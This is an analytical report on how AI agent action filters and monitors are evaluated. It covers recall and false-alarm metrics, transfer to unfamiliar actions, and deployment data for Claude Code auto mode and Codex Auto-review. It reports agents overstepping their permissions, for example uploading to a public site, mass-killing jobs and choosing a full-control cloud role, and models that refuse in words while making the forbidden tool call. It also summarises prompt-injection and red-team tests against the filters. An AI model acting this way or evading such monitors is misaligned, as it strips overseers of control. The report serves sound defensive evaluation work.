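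Recall at a fixed, low false-alarm rate, such as 1%, is a more practical figure. Developers can also plot precision against recall at a stated base rate. A filter that only outputs yes or no has no curve unless the developer can make it stricter or more lenient. Anthropic has published two points for Claude Code's filter, one for the first stage alone and one for both stages. Which point is better depends on how bad each kind of error is.

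### Why accuracy and F1 mislead

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can look good even if a filter catches nothing, as with the text-safety model on TS-Bench-Dojo. The F1 score leaves out the harmless actions that the filter correctly allowed. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows both measures for a filter with 83% recall and a 0.4% false-alarm rate.

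| Share of actions that are harmful | Filter's accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging anything | Filter's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91.3% | 50% | 0.91 |
| 1 in 100 | 99.4% | 99% | 0.75 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 0.28 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.6% | 99.99% | 0.04 |

When 1 in 1,000 actions or fewer are harmful, the filter is less accurate than no filter, even though it stops most of the harm. Zhao and colleagues similarly found, in tests of seven prediction models, that a model could have fairly high accuracy and still miss many of the risky cases.

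F1 avoids that mistake, but it changes with the share of harmful actions in the test set. The same filter scores 0.91 on a balanced test set and 0.04 when harm is very rare, so F1 scores can't be compared across test sets with different shares. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, however much damage a missed harm or a false alarm would do.

The filter with the best F1 may raise too many false alarms to be usable. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) compares seven methods for catching unauthorised requests to web applications, a task close to action filtering. The method with the highest F1 caught every unauthorised request but also flagged 33.65% of the legitimate ones. Its F1 of 56.63% implies that about six in ten of its flags were wrong. Another method had higher precision and fewer false alarms but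 caught fewer unauthorised requests.

### Why an approval rate isn't a false-alarm rate

OpenAI measures the usability of Auto-review by how often it approves requests. Trębacz and colleagues report that, on internal traffic, it approved 99.1% of the requests to act outside the sandbox. Some of the denials may have been correct, and Auto-review may have let some harmful actions through, so the remaining 0.9% should not be read as the false-alarm rate.

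Two filters can have the same approval rate even if only one of them stops harmful requests. For example, two filters could each review 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. The first denies 90 harmless requests and approves all 10 harmful ones. The second denies 80 harmless requests and all 10 harmful ones. Each filter denies 90 requests in total, so both have an approval rate of 99.1%.

OpenAI sampled requests that users had approved, so most of the denials are probably false alarms. Some may be correct, though, because users may have approved harmful requests. Claude Code users' 97% approval rate is similarly ambiguous because it could reflect safe commands, careless clicking or both.

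Approval and denial rates also depend on which actions are counted. OpenAI's "effective" approval rate of 99.93% counts every action the agent took. In its illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the filter, which denied 7 of the remaining 720. The denial rate is therefore 0.07% of all actions, or about 1% of those reviewed.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter for production use, uses approval and block rates only to find examples worth investigating. To estimate error rates, it requires examples with known labels or an independently judged sample. That sample must include approved actions, or it won't show the harmful actions the filter missed.

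### Artificial harms and real ones

Developers often measure recall on artificial harmful actions, and the result depends heavily on how they create those actions. For Claude Code's filter alone, published miss rates range from under 6% to 81%.

| Harmful actions in the test | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks written with Apollo Research, after fixes | 7% |
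| 1,053 dangerous commands, also shown to paid testers | 11% |
| 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, outside stress test | up to 81% |

The last figure comes from the test by Ji and colleagues, and *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) lists it beside Anthropic's 17%. The tests used different versions of the filter and different harms, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of artificial data. But it does show that a filter's miss rate means little without a description of the test.

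Artificial examples of harmful actions can be too easy to catch, for instance if the writer makes the danger obvious, or too hard. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, looked for attacks that would get past the filter, and Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

The result can depend on which types of harm a test includes. Auto-review caught 99.3% of OpenAI's synthetic prompt-injection cases that involved running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The figure fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. OpenAI says the additional misses were mostly cases the filter rated as not serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed with those ratings. Some of these misses may therefore be labeling errors.

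A developer can partly correct for an unrepresentative test by measuring recall separately for each type of harm and weighting the results by how often each type occurs in practice. Suppose a filter catches 95% of data leaks and 80% of overeager deletions. Its overall recall is 87.5% on a test with equal numbers of both, but if nine in ten real harms are deletions, its expected recall in practice is 81.5%. The correction requires a rough estimate of how common each type of harm is, and it can't account for types that are missing from the test.

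### Why blocks aren't prevented harms

A product's logs can show how many actions the filter blocked, but some of those blocks are false alarms, and when harmful actions are rare, most may be. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at its customer Gusto included a denial, and calls this evidence that the filter is "doing real work". But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. If the filter checks that many actions in a typical Gusto session, false alarms alone could explain the 10% figure.

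A correct block may also prevent no harm if the action would have failed anyway, for example because the agent lacked permission on the server. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) counts attempts and effects separately. In one condition, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of runs, but only 41% of runs had a harmful effect. A filter that blocked every attempt would therefore have prevented harm in at most half of the runs where it intervened. Attempts are still worth counting because they might cause harm if the other safeguards failed.

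Retries can inflate the number of blocks further. If an agent tries to delete the same branch three times and then gives up, the log shows three blocks, but the filter prevented at most one harm. If a fourth attempt succeeds, the log still shows three blocks even though the branch was deleted. What happens after a block is better evidence of the filter's effect than the number of blocks. In OpenAI's snapshot, the agent found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

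### Comparing sessions from real use

Another approach is to compare harm in real sessions with and without the filter. Anthropic did a version of this with sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

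Among flagged sessions, the rate of serious harm was 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, a reduction of 3.9 percentage points, or 62%. Because the comparison is with manual approval, it doesn't show how much harm the filter prevents compared with no check at all. It also covers only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions was flagged in each mode. If its systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, serious harm found this way would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, so auto mode would have had the higher rate.

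Users also chose their own mode, so people who turned on auto mode may have had different projects or habits from those who kept approving each action. Randomly assigning users to a mode would remove this problem, but harmful actions are so rare that the trial would need a very large number of sessions.

### What a sound report should state

Abbasi and colleagues end with recommendations for testing detectors of hijacked agents, and several apply equally to action filters. Combined with the problems above, they suggest that a report on a filter should include:

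- the number of harmful outcomes on the same tasks with and without the filter, and how many tasks the agent completed in each case
- the raw counts behind every rate, with confidence intervals that allow for repeated runs and related cases
- recall for each type of harm, and whether the examples were real or artificial
- the false-alarm rate on ordinary actions and, separately, on harmless ones that look dangerous
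- precision at several base rates, clearly marked as assumptions if nobody has measured the real one
- how the developer chose the threshold, which should be fixed before the final test
- who labelled the actions, and whether they also checked a sample of those that the filter allowed
- what share of the agent's actions the filter never reviews
- what the agent did after each block, including whether the harm happened anyway

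## How well do filters carry over to actions they were not trained on?

Filters often make many more errors on actions unlike those they were built for. The size of the change varies widely between tests published in 2026 and depends on what the filter learned to detect, how much of the situation it can read, and how the researchers labelled the actions.

### Text classifiers applied to actions

A developer who already has a classifier for chatbot conversations could reuse it on an agent's actions. Ray (2026) tested this in *What Can Be Enforced?* with Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's text-safety model. On a curated set of 60 tool calls, it flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the permitted calls. On 132 items from AgentDojo, it flagged 54% of the harmful items and 10% of the harmless ones. Its false-alarm rate barely changed, but its miss rate tripled, from 15% to 46%. The second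 set has only 35 harmful items, so the 95% confidence interval for the 54% figure is wide, from about 38% to 70%.

Llama Guard is trained on categories of unsafe content, such as violent crime and hate speech, so it learns to notice the words and topics that go with each category. A harmful action may contain none of them. For example, "Send the March invoice to this address" reads the same whether the address belongs to the company's accountant or to a stranger. The action is harmful when it doesn't match what the user authorised, and no category of unsafe content describes that mismatch.

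The AgentDojo test may make Llama Guard look weaker than it is. The items are written instructions, not tool calls, and Ray labelled them by source rather than individually, counting the 97 from users as harmless and the 35 from attackers as violations. Llama Guard received the text without its source, and some of the attackers' instructions look like ordinary requests. A panel of models from seven companies agreed with one another more than with these labels. These problems can't fully explain Llama Guard's score, though, because some general models did better on the same items.

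Ray also tested whether models use information about an instruction's origin when they have it. In each of 123 pairs, the action and the wording were identical, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from an untrusted tool result in the other. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the tool-result version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 and gave both versions the same score in the other 108, so giving a small filter more context may achieve little.

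Agents' own refusals show a similar gap between text and actions. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, and each sometimes refused a harmful request in words while making the forbidden tool call. The researchers counted 219 such cases even with prompts that stressed safety. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares chat refusals with tool calls on 2,304 prompts. Models made the tool call for up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal behind chat refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Neither study tested a separate filter, but both suggest that good results on text do not reliably predict good results on actions.

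### Computer-use agents and DeAction

*OSGuard* (June 2026) contains 324 human-labelled actions, of which 80 are allowed, 116 are unrelated to the task but harmless, and 128 are unsafe. Some actions come from ordinary runs, and some are suggestions that a model made partway through a run. Others come from runs in which the researchers changed the computer's contents to create a hazard. In one of these, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, but the browser also holds other history that should stay.

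Three of the four filters tested are general models with a written prompt. The fourth is DeAction, which Ning and colleagues built alongside MisActBench. In these tests, DeAction and one of the prompted filters both run on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Filter | Accuracy, three labels | Allowed actions blocked | Unsafe actions labelled "unsafe" | Unsafe actions let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80% | about 4% | about 70% | about 13% |
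| GPT 5.1 | 63% | about 15% | about 73% | 15–25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 30% | 48% | up to 15% |
| DeAction | 58% | about 10% | 21% | 20–25% |

The figures marked "about" and those in the last column are estimates calculated from the published precision, recall and F1 scores and the number of actions in each class.

DeAction's accuracy was 84% on MisActBench and 58% on the new actions. The researchers conclude that it transfers poorly to unsafe actions, since it labelled only 21% of them "unsafe". But it seems to have labelled more than half of them "unrelated", which also stops the action. If the only question is whether to allow or block, its accuracy on the new actions is about 81%. MisActBench's basic question also has two possible answers, aligned or misaligned. If the 84% refers to that question, DeAction's decisions to block carried over fairly well, but its ability to distinguish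 dangerous actions from irrelevant ones did not. That would matter in a product that sends only dangerous actions to a person.

The filters did worst on the 58 actions from runs with added hazards. Gemini labelled 50% of these correctly and GPT 5.1 labelled 57% correctly. A filter that labelled every action "allowed" would have scored 53%, because 31 of the 58 were.

The researchers then ran an agent on 45 complete tasks with added hazards. Gemini, the best filter in the comparison with 80% accuracy on single actions, made almost no difference. Without a filter, the agent finished 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With Gemini, it finished 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and ran out of attempts on the other two. The filter turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another unsafe run, but it also halted a run that had been safe without it.

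### Hand-written rules and general models

Yang compared fixed rules with general models on two sets of actions. The first has 630 actions similar to those the rules were written for. Yang had patched the rules over time, so this set did not test them on unseen actions. The second has 189 actions that Yang compiled independently of the rules, about half of them attacks that look like ordinary work. A second annotator relabelled these actions without seeing the original labels, and the new labels closely matched the originals (κ = 0.82).

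| Filter | False alarms, familiar set | Misses, familiar set | False alarms, new set | Misses, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 2.1% | 6.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek | 1.6% | 8.1% | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.1% | 7.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.7% | 1.7% | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.6% | 9.9% | 1.7% | 4.6% |

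Here, a miss is a harmful action that the filter allowed or only warned about, and a warning on a harmless action counts as a false alarm.

On the new actions, the rules missed about nine times the share of harmful actions and flagged about ten times the share of harmless ones. Yang's summary gives four models' accuracy on these actions as between 83.6% and 85.2%, but the results table shows only three in that range and lists Haiku at 75.7%.

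Yang tested whether the rules were merely incomplete by writing more of them for cloud services, using separate development examples of the same kinds of threat. Overall accuracy rose from 48% to 56% and the miss rate fell to 33.3%. But accuracy didn't change for database actions, software packages or harmless monitoring work. Harmful and harmless actions often look alike in these categories, so a rule that catches the harmful ones also catches harmless ones. Opus 4.8 scored between 78% and 86% in these categories.

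Yang argues that no number of rules could close this gap. The experiment supports this claim for rules that match the text of a single command, but a rule could also check facts such as who owns a database. A model can't tell two identical commands apart either, unless it has information about their purpose or target.

Yang tested his own system, and the new set is small. Judging from the percentages, it has about 58 harmless actions, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5% even if the measured rate were zero.

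### False alarms on household tasks

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested six filters on agents that control a simulated household robot. Its 300 harmless tasks come from an existing benchmark, SafeAgentBench, which had already sorted tasks into safe and unsafe.

A version of Llama Guard 3 that can also read images wrongly stopped 2.7% of the harmless tasks when it read only the user's instruction, but 21.7% when it read the agent's detailed plan instead. With a different model as the agent, it wrongly stopped 18.4% when it read the plans. One proposed explanation is that a plan spells out movements using verbs that look risky out of context. For example, an instruction to make toast might become steps for slicing bread and switching on an appliance.

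These false alarms made the agent less useful. It completed 64.8% of the harmless tasks without a filter and 53.0% when Llama Guard read its plans. Reading the plan didn't reduce misses either. Llama Guard missed 40% of the harmful instructions written to get past safeguards when it read the instruction, and 44% when it read the plan.

Giving the filter a camera image along with the plan cut its false alarm rate from 21.7% to 11.7% but raised its miss rate to 66%. The image mostly shows ordinary household objects, which may have made the filter more likely to label any plan safe.

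Two other filters were at opposite extremes. AgentSpec, which uses only fixed rules, stopped 3.4% of the harmless tasks but missed about 80% of the harmful instructions. RoboSafe, which has a language model reason about every movement, missed 7% of the harmful instructions but stopped 91% of the harmless tasks, so the agent completed 11% of them.

### Small specialised filters and large general models

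A specialised filter can match a much larger model on the kind of action it was trained for. StepGuard, which has 4 billion parameters and was trained on agents' actions, did about as well as GPT-5.4 on average. Llama Guard and the content filter in Jing and colleagues' permission test were trained on unsafe text instead. Llama Guard did worse than general models on AgentDojo, and the content filter approved nearly everything.

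Specialised models that accept a written policy are more flexible. *SafePyramid* (2026) compares five of them with large general models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard did much better when the researchers selected and organised the relevant rules for it. Part of its difficulty was therefore finding the right rules in a long policy, which a company could do for it. It still had trouble when a policy introduced unfamiliar concepts that it had to learn.

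A model's size alone is a poor guide to how well it detects harmful actions. Ray had 23 models score the AgentDojo items, and the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, with no consistent advantage for larger models. None was reliably better than Gemma 2, a general model with 9 billion parameters. But the test had only 35 harmful items and could typically detect only AUROC differences of about 0.10 or more, so it doesn't show that a 9-billion-parameter model is as good as the largest ones.

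Wang and colleagues measured how much time each filter added to a harmless household task. The false-alarm rates below come from runs with a different agent model, DeepSeek-V3.2, but the filters rank similarly with both models.

| Kind of filter | Time added per task | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules (AgentSpec) | under 0.01 seconds | 4% |
| Fine-tuned classifiers (Llama Guard, EMBGuard) | 0.1–0.6 seconds | 2–27% |
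| Rules that a language model adapts to the scene (RoboGuard) | 7.6 seconds | 3% |
| Several models that debate the instruction (MADRA) | 9.7 seconds | 6% |
| A language model that reasons about each movement (RoboSafe) | 22.8 seconds | 75% |

The slow filters take longer largely because they call a model several times or have it reason at length. A single yes-or-no answer, like the first check in Claude Code's filter, would take much less time.

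Wang and colleagues measured delay but not price, which can be roughly estimated from model size. The computing a model needs for each word grows in proportion to its number of parameters, so a model with 4 billion parameters needs about a seventeenth as much as one with 70 billion. Fixed rules can also save money by deciding the easy cases. In a simulation by Yang, the system turned some of the model's decisions into new rules, and the share of actions that needed the model fell from 50% to 44%. Yang deliberately made half of the simulated traffic hard to judge, so the saving could be larger in ordinary work.

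### Where the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from the choice of actions, which can change even a single model's results. In Yang's tests, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 19.7% of the harmless actions in one set and 6.9% in the other, while DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6% to 31.0% across the same sets. The prompt and test procedure were the same for both sets, so the actions and their labels must account for most of the difference. A company choosing the model with fewer false alarms would pick DeepSeek based on the first set and GPT-5.5 based on the second.

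Stronger models seem to make fewer errors overall, but whether misses or false alarms fall varies from one model to another. Yang's results only partly support his conclusion that extra capability reduces false alarms but not misses, because even the smallest model catches the attacks that rules miss. The Claude models showed the opposite on the new set, where Haiku missed 11.5% of the harmful actions and Opus 4.6%, while Haiku raised no false alarms and Opus raised one or two. DeepSeek fits his description, with few misses and many false alarms. In *OSGuard*, the most accurate model, Gemini, had far fewer false alarms than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but may have let through a similar share of unsafe actions.

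The studies also seem to disagree about whether more information helps, probably more because they gave the filters different kinds of information than because they used different datasets. Llama Guard performed worse when given the plan, while Wu and colleagues' filter performed far better when given a report of a command's actual effects. A plan mostly repeats the instruction in more detail, but an effects report can show that a command deleted the source code.

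Some figures aren't comparable because the filters detect different things. *GuardianAgentBench* reports a false-alarm rate of 0.5% across 580 scenarios, but many of the failures in its tests are missing or wrongly chosen tool calls rather than harmful actions. Its filter recovered about a fifth of the failures.

### What a benchmark score can predict

Poor results on a benchmark are better evidence that a filter is weak than good results are that it is strong. Ray ran the same models on four datasets, including InjecAgent, another collection of attackers' and users' instructions. The table gives the AUROC for each.

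| Model | 60 curated tool calls | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.998 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.997 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Llama 3.1 ranked last on every set, so a poor ranking seems to carry over. Its scores were less consistent. It scored 0.96 on the curated tool calls but close to chance (0.5) on two of the other sets. Testing it only on the curated calls, which were easy, would have made it look nearly as good as the other models.

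Even within AgentDojo, results vary with the workplace being simulated. The largest Qwen model scored 0.88 on banking tasks and 0.64 on tasks in Slack, a messaging program. The banking group had only nine harmful items and the Slack group only five, so part of that gap could be chance.

A score on fixed examples also can't measure how an agent responds to being blocked. Ray placed two of the Qwen models between an agent and its tools and ran 949 AgentDojo tasks with each.

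| Filter | Tool calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion, higher threshold | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion, lower threshold | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller model scores lower than the larger one on all three sets where Ray reports both, yet it stopped more attacks because its threshold made it block most of what the agent tried to do. On office tasks such as email and calendars, it blocked 85% of the calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%, although no attack succeeded there even without it. The larger model's reduction in successful attacks could be due to chance. When Ray reran 389 of the tasks with the larger model, 29 attacks succeeded only without the filter and 22 succeeded only with it. A block can make the agent try something else and encounter an attack it would otherwise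 have avoided.

An organisation can instead set the threshold with its own examples. Ray uses a standard method that starts with n known harmful actions and a miss rate δ that the organisation is willing to accept. It runs the filter on these actions, sorts their risk scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score:

k = (n + 1) × δ, rounded down

With too few harmful examples, k is zero and the filter has to block everything. A target of 5% needs at least 19 harmful examples, and a target of 1% needs 99. Ray had 35 but used half of them at a time, which is fewer than 19, so all 23 models blocked every action at the 5% target. At the 10% target, Gemma 2 missed 1% of the harmful items but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

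The method keeps the average miss rate within the target only if future harmful actions resemble the examples. A new workplace may have few examples of its own, and those borrowed from a public benchmark may not resemble the harmful actions that occur there. The filter's false-alarm rate is much easier to measure, because the organisation can run the filter on a few thousand ordinary actions without letting it block anything, then have someone check what it flagged.

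## What have filters done in everyday use?

OpenAI and Anthropic run filters on the coding agents used by their own staff and by their customers, and both have published figures from that use. Most of these figures measure how rarely the filters interrupt people. There is less evidence on how much harm the filters prevent.

### Auto-review at OpenAI

Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands, but can't use the network. It has to request approval for anything else. Until April 2026, users could either answer these requests themselves or give Codex full access. Auto-review sends the requests to a second Codex agent instead.

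OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* lists the requests that this second agent judges, including shell commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections, edits outside the chosen folder and visits to new websites. Actions run without review if the sandbox already allows them. The user still decides whether Codex may control a desktop application.

At release, the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 with little reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful models were better at recognising risk and working out what the user wanted in OpenAI's tests.

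Codex's reviewer receives a condensed transcript of the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their outputs. Claude Code's filter doesn't receive the agent's own words or, in most cases, the outputs. The extra material could help in the branch example. Codex needs network access to delete a branch from a shared server, so the deletion would go to the reviewer, which might also have the list of branches the agent looked up. But tool outputs can also expose the reviewer to text an attacker has planted in a file or on a web page.

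The illustrative snapshot of 10,000 internal actions from Trębacz and colleagues breaks down as follows.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Codex interrupted the user three times with Auto-review, compared with the 720 times it would have with manual approval. This 240-fold reduction is consistent with OpenAI's general claim of roughly 200-fold. It shows that the system is convenient, but not that it stops harmful actions, since a reviewer that approved everything would cause no interruptions. The numbers also depend on the sandbox, because a stricter one would send more actions to review.

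After a denial, the agent receives the reviewer's reason and an instruction not to reach the same result by a workaround. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees can approve one denied action for one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which considers the user's approval but can still deny the action.

### What Auto-review misses

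OpenAI's ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions to measure recall, so the company tested Auto-review on synthetic ones. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases, so outsiders can't calculate a confidence interval.

The reviewer's recall was 96.1% on another test, the hard version of MonitoringBench. A trajectory counted as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, so this figure doesn't show how often the reviewer would have stopped the harmful action itself.

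These figures apply only to actions that reach the reviewer. If s is the share of harmful actions that require leaving the sandbox, and R is the reviewer's recall on them, the share of all harmful actions that it stops is:

Overall recall = s × R

A filter that catches 90.3% of the harmful actions it reviews (R) would catch about 63% of all harmful actions if seven in ten needed to leave the sandbox, and 27% if three in ten did. Actions that stay inside the sandbox aren't reviewed. The sandbox limits the damage they can do, but an agent can still delete the wrong file in the user's project.

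OpenAI acknowledges this gap, and its researchers also found ways to mislead the reviewer. It recommends using Auto-review alongside a well-designed sandbox and other monitoring, as its own staff do. OpenAI (2026) says its administrators require the sandbox, block some websites and require approval for unfamiliar ones. When security software reports something unusual, another AI agent analyzes the Codex logs for the security team. OpenAI therefore had several other safeguards in place when it had the good experience it reports with Auto-review, and a user who turns on only the reviewer may have a different one.

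### Harm in real Claude Code sessions

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions used only accounts whose owners had agreed to data analysis. The grading model scored each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured how severe any harm was. Overwriting a temporary file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

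The rates of 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode are for harm of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Anthropic reports that auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level tested.

Users in this comparison chose their own mode, so the filter may not have caused the whole difference. Users with manual approval may also have checked less than the name suggests. In June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules cover anything run with Python or a similar program. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules. Some of the harm in the manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that neither a person nor a filter checked.

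Another difference between the groups could hide some of the filter's benefit. Agents in auto mode work longer without stopping, so each session probably contains more actions and more chances for something to go wrong. Comparing the groups per action rather than per session might favour auto mode more strongly.

The share of sessions flagged in each mode is unknown, and the grading adds more uncertainty because Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with the grading model or how many sessions the model graded. A difference between 6.3% and 2.4% would be very unlikely to arise by chance with 1,000 sessions in each group, but it easily could with 100, where it would mean about six sessions against two.

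Anthropic also describes three actions that the filter blocked among its own staff:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.
- During a long session, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors.
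- A user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

In all three cases, the filter stopped an action that could clearly have caused damage, and no attacker was involved. But Anthropic selected these examples, and it gives no comparable list of harmful actions that the filter let through.

### Tests with outside companies

Anthropic also worked with two outside companies that attacked the filter. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the filter. On a retest, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The retest included both new attacks and ones Apollo had already shared with Anthropic, so the miss rate on new attacks alone could be higher.

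The prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from the second company, Trajectory Labs, also covered Codex. It made 720 attempts for each combination of model and mode, using Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July 2026.

| Model and product | Attacks that succeeded without a filter | Attacks that succeeded with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
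| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Claude Code had the better result, but its auto mode had almost nothing to stop because the Claude models rarely followed the planted instructions. In Codex, 137 attacks succeeded with full access and 42 with Auto-review, a 69% reduction. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for all of this reduction.

Other details of the test limit what it shows about the two products. Trajectory Labs connected both to a browser through its own software, so the test didn't cover the safeguards in either company's browser extension. It developed the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, which may have made them more or less effective against other models. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic notes that the results could differ with the new version.

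Anthropic's fourth source of evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than people did.

### An independent stress test of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, published by Ji and colleagues in April 2026, reports much worse results on ambiguous maintenance requests. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each request, a fixed rule determined which items the agent was allowed to change. Another model judged every action against that rule, and a person who checked 50 of the judgments agreed with 44.

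| Task | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling computing jobs | 17 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Removing stored files | 78 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| Deleting branches | 17 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Restarting services | 3 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| All tasks | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

The 51 unsafe file edits that the filter never reviewed account for only about 11 points of the 64-point gap between this 81% and Anthropic's 17%. Without those edits, the filter's misses fall from 115 to 64, out of the 91 unsafe actions it did review, which is still a miss rate of 70%.

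Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the tasks, though the filter versions also differed. The researchers deliberately made permitted and forbidden items hard to tell apart, whereas someone had already noticed the problem in each of Anthropic's overeager actions.

The filter seemed to respond more to how dangerous an action looked than to whether the user had authorised it. It missed 75% of unsafe actions when requests concerned live or shared systems, compared with 88% for development systems, but its false-alarm rate was higher (35% compared with 9%). It also missed a larger share of unsafe actions when the request named one target (94%) than when it covered a wide range (78%), though the mix of tasks explains part of this difference.

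Ji and colleagues also ran the same requests with permission checks turned off. Claude Code completed 29.7% of the 128 tasks safely without the filter and 32.8% with it, a difference of four tasks. Nearly all the improvement came from restarting services, where five more tasks ended safely. The researchers credit the filter with blocking unauthorised restarts, but they counted only one correct block in that group. They also ran each request only once in each mode, so chance may explain much of the improvement.

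### Auto mode on office tasks

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, later tested Claude Code's auto mode and four research systems on 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, such as paying bills and managing a calendar. For each task, a program generated tool calls that the task didn't need and submitted them to each system to see which it would allow if an agent attempted them.

In one task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment. The correct new amount is 1,200. The program also proposed changing it to 0 or 0.01, and auto mode refused both while allowing the correct amount. Other unneeded calls included a harmless check of the account balance and one that redirected a different payment to an attacker.

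To stop the harmless calls from dominating the result, Sharma and colleagues weighted each call by the harm it could do. A reversible action that affects only the user counts as 1, and an irreversible payment counts as 27. With w as a call's weight, the score is:

Open privilege = (sum of w over the unneeded calls allowed) / (sum of w over all unneeded calls)

Auto mode scored 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 34%. Without the weights, it allowed 54% of the unneeded calls, so it was more likely to refuse dangerous calls than less dangerous ones. But a simple list that permitted each task's required tools, however the agent used them, would have scored 36%.

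The other four systems were stricter. Progent writes a list of permitted tools and arguments for each task and updates it as the agent works. Permission Assistant predicts whether a user would approve a call. CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from, and AC4A writes an access policy once at the start. All five used Claude Sonnet 5 to make their decisions.

| System | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Legitimate calls refused | Fall in tasks completed |
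|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 30% | 1–3% | 3.4 points |
| Progent | 10% | 13% | 0 points |
| Permission Assistant | 8% | 5% | 11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 9% | 32% | 21.6 points |
| AC4A | 11% | 29% | 35.1 points |

Auto mode refused very few legitimate calls but allowed the most unneeded ones. A strict filter doesn't always make an agent less useful. Progent scored 10%, and the agent completed as many tasks with it as without it. The agent model differed between some systems, so the last column compares each system only with its own unfiltered run.

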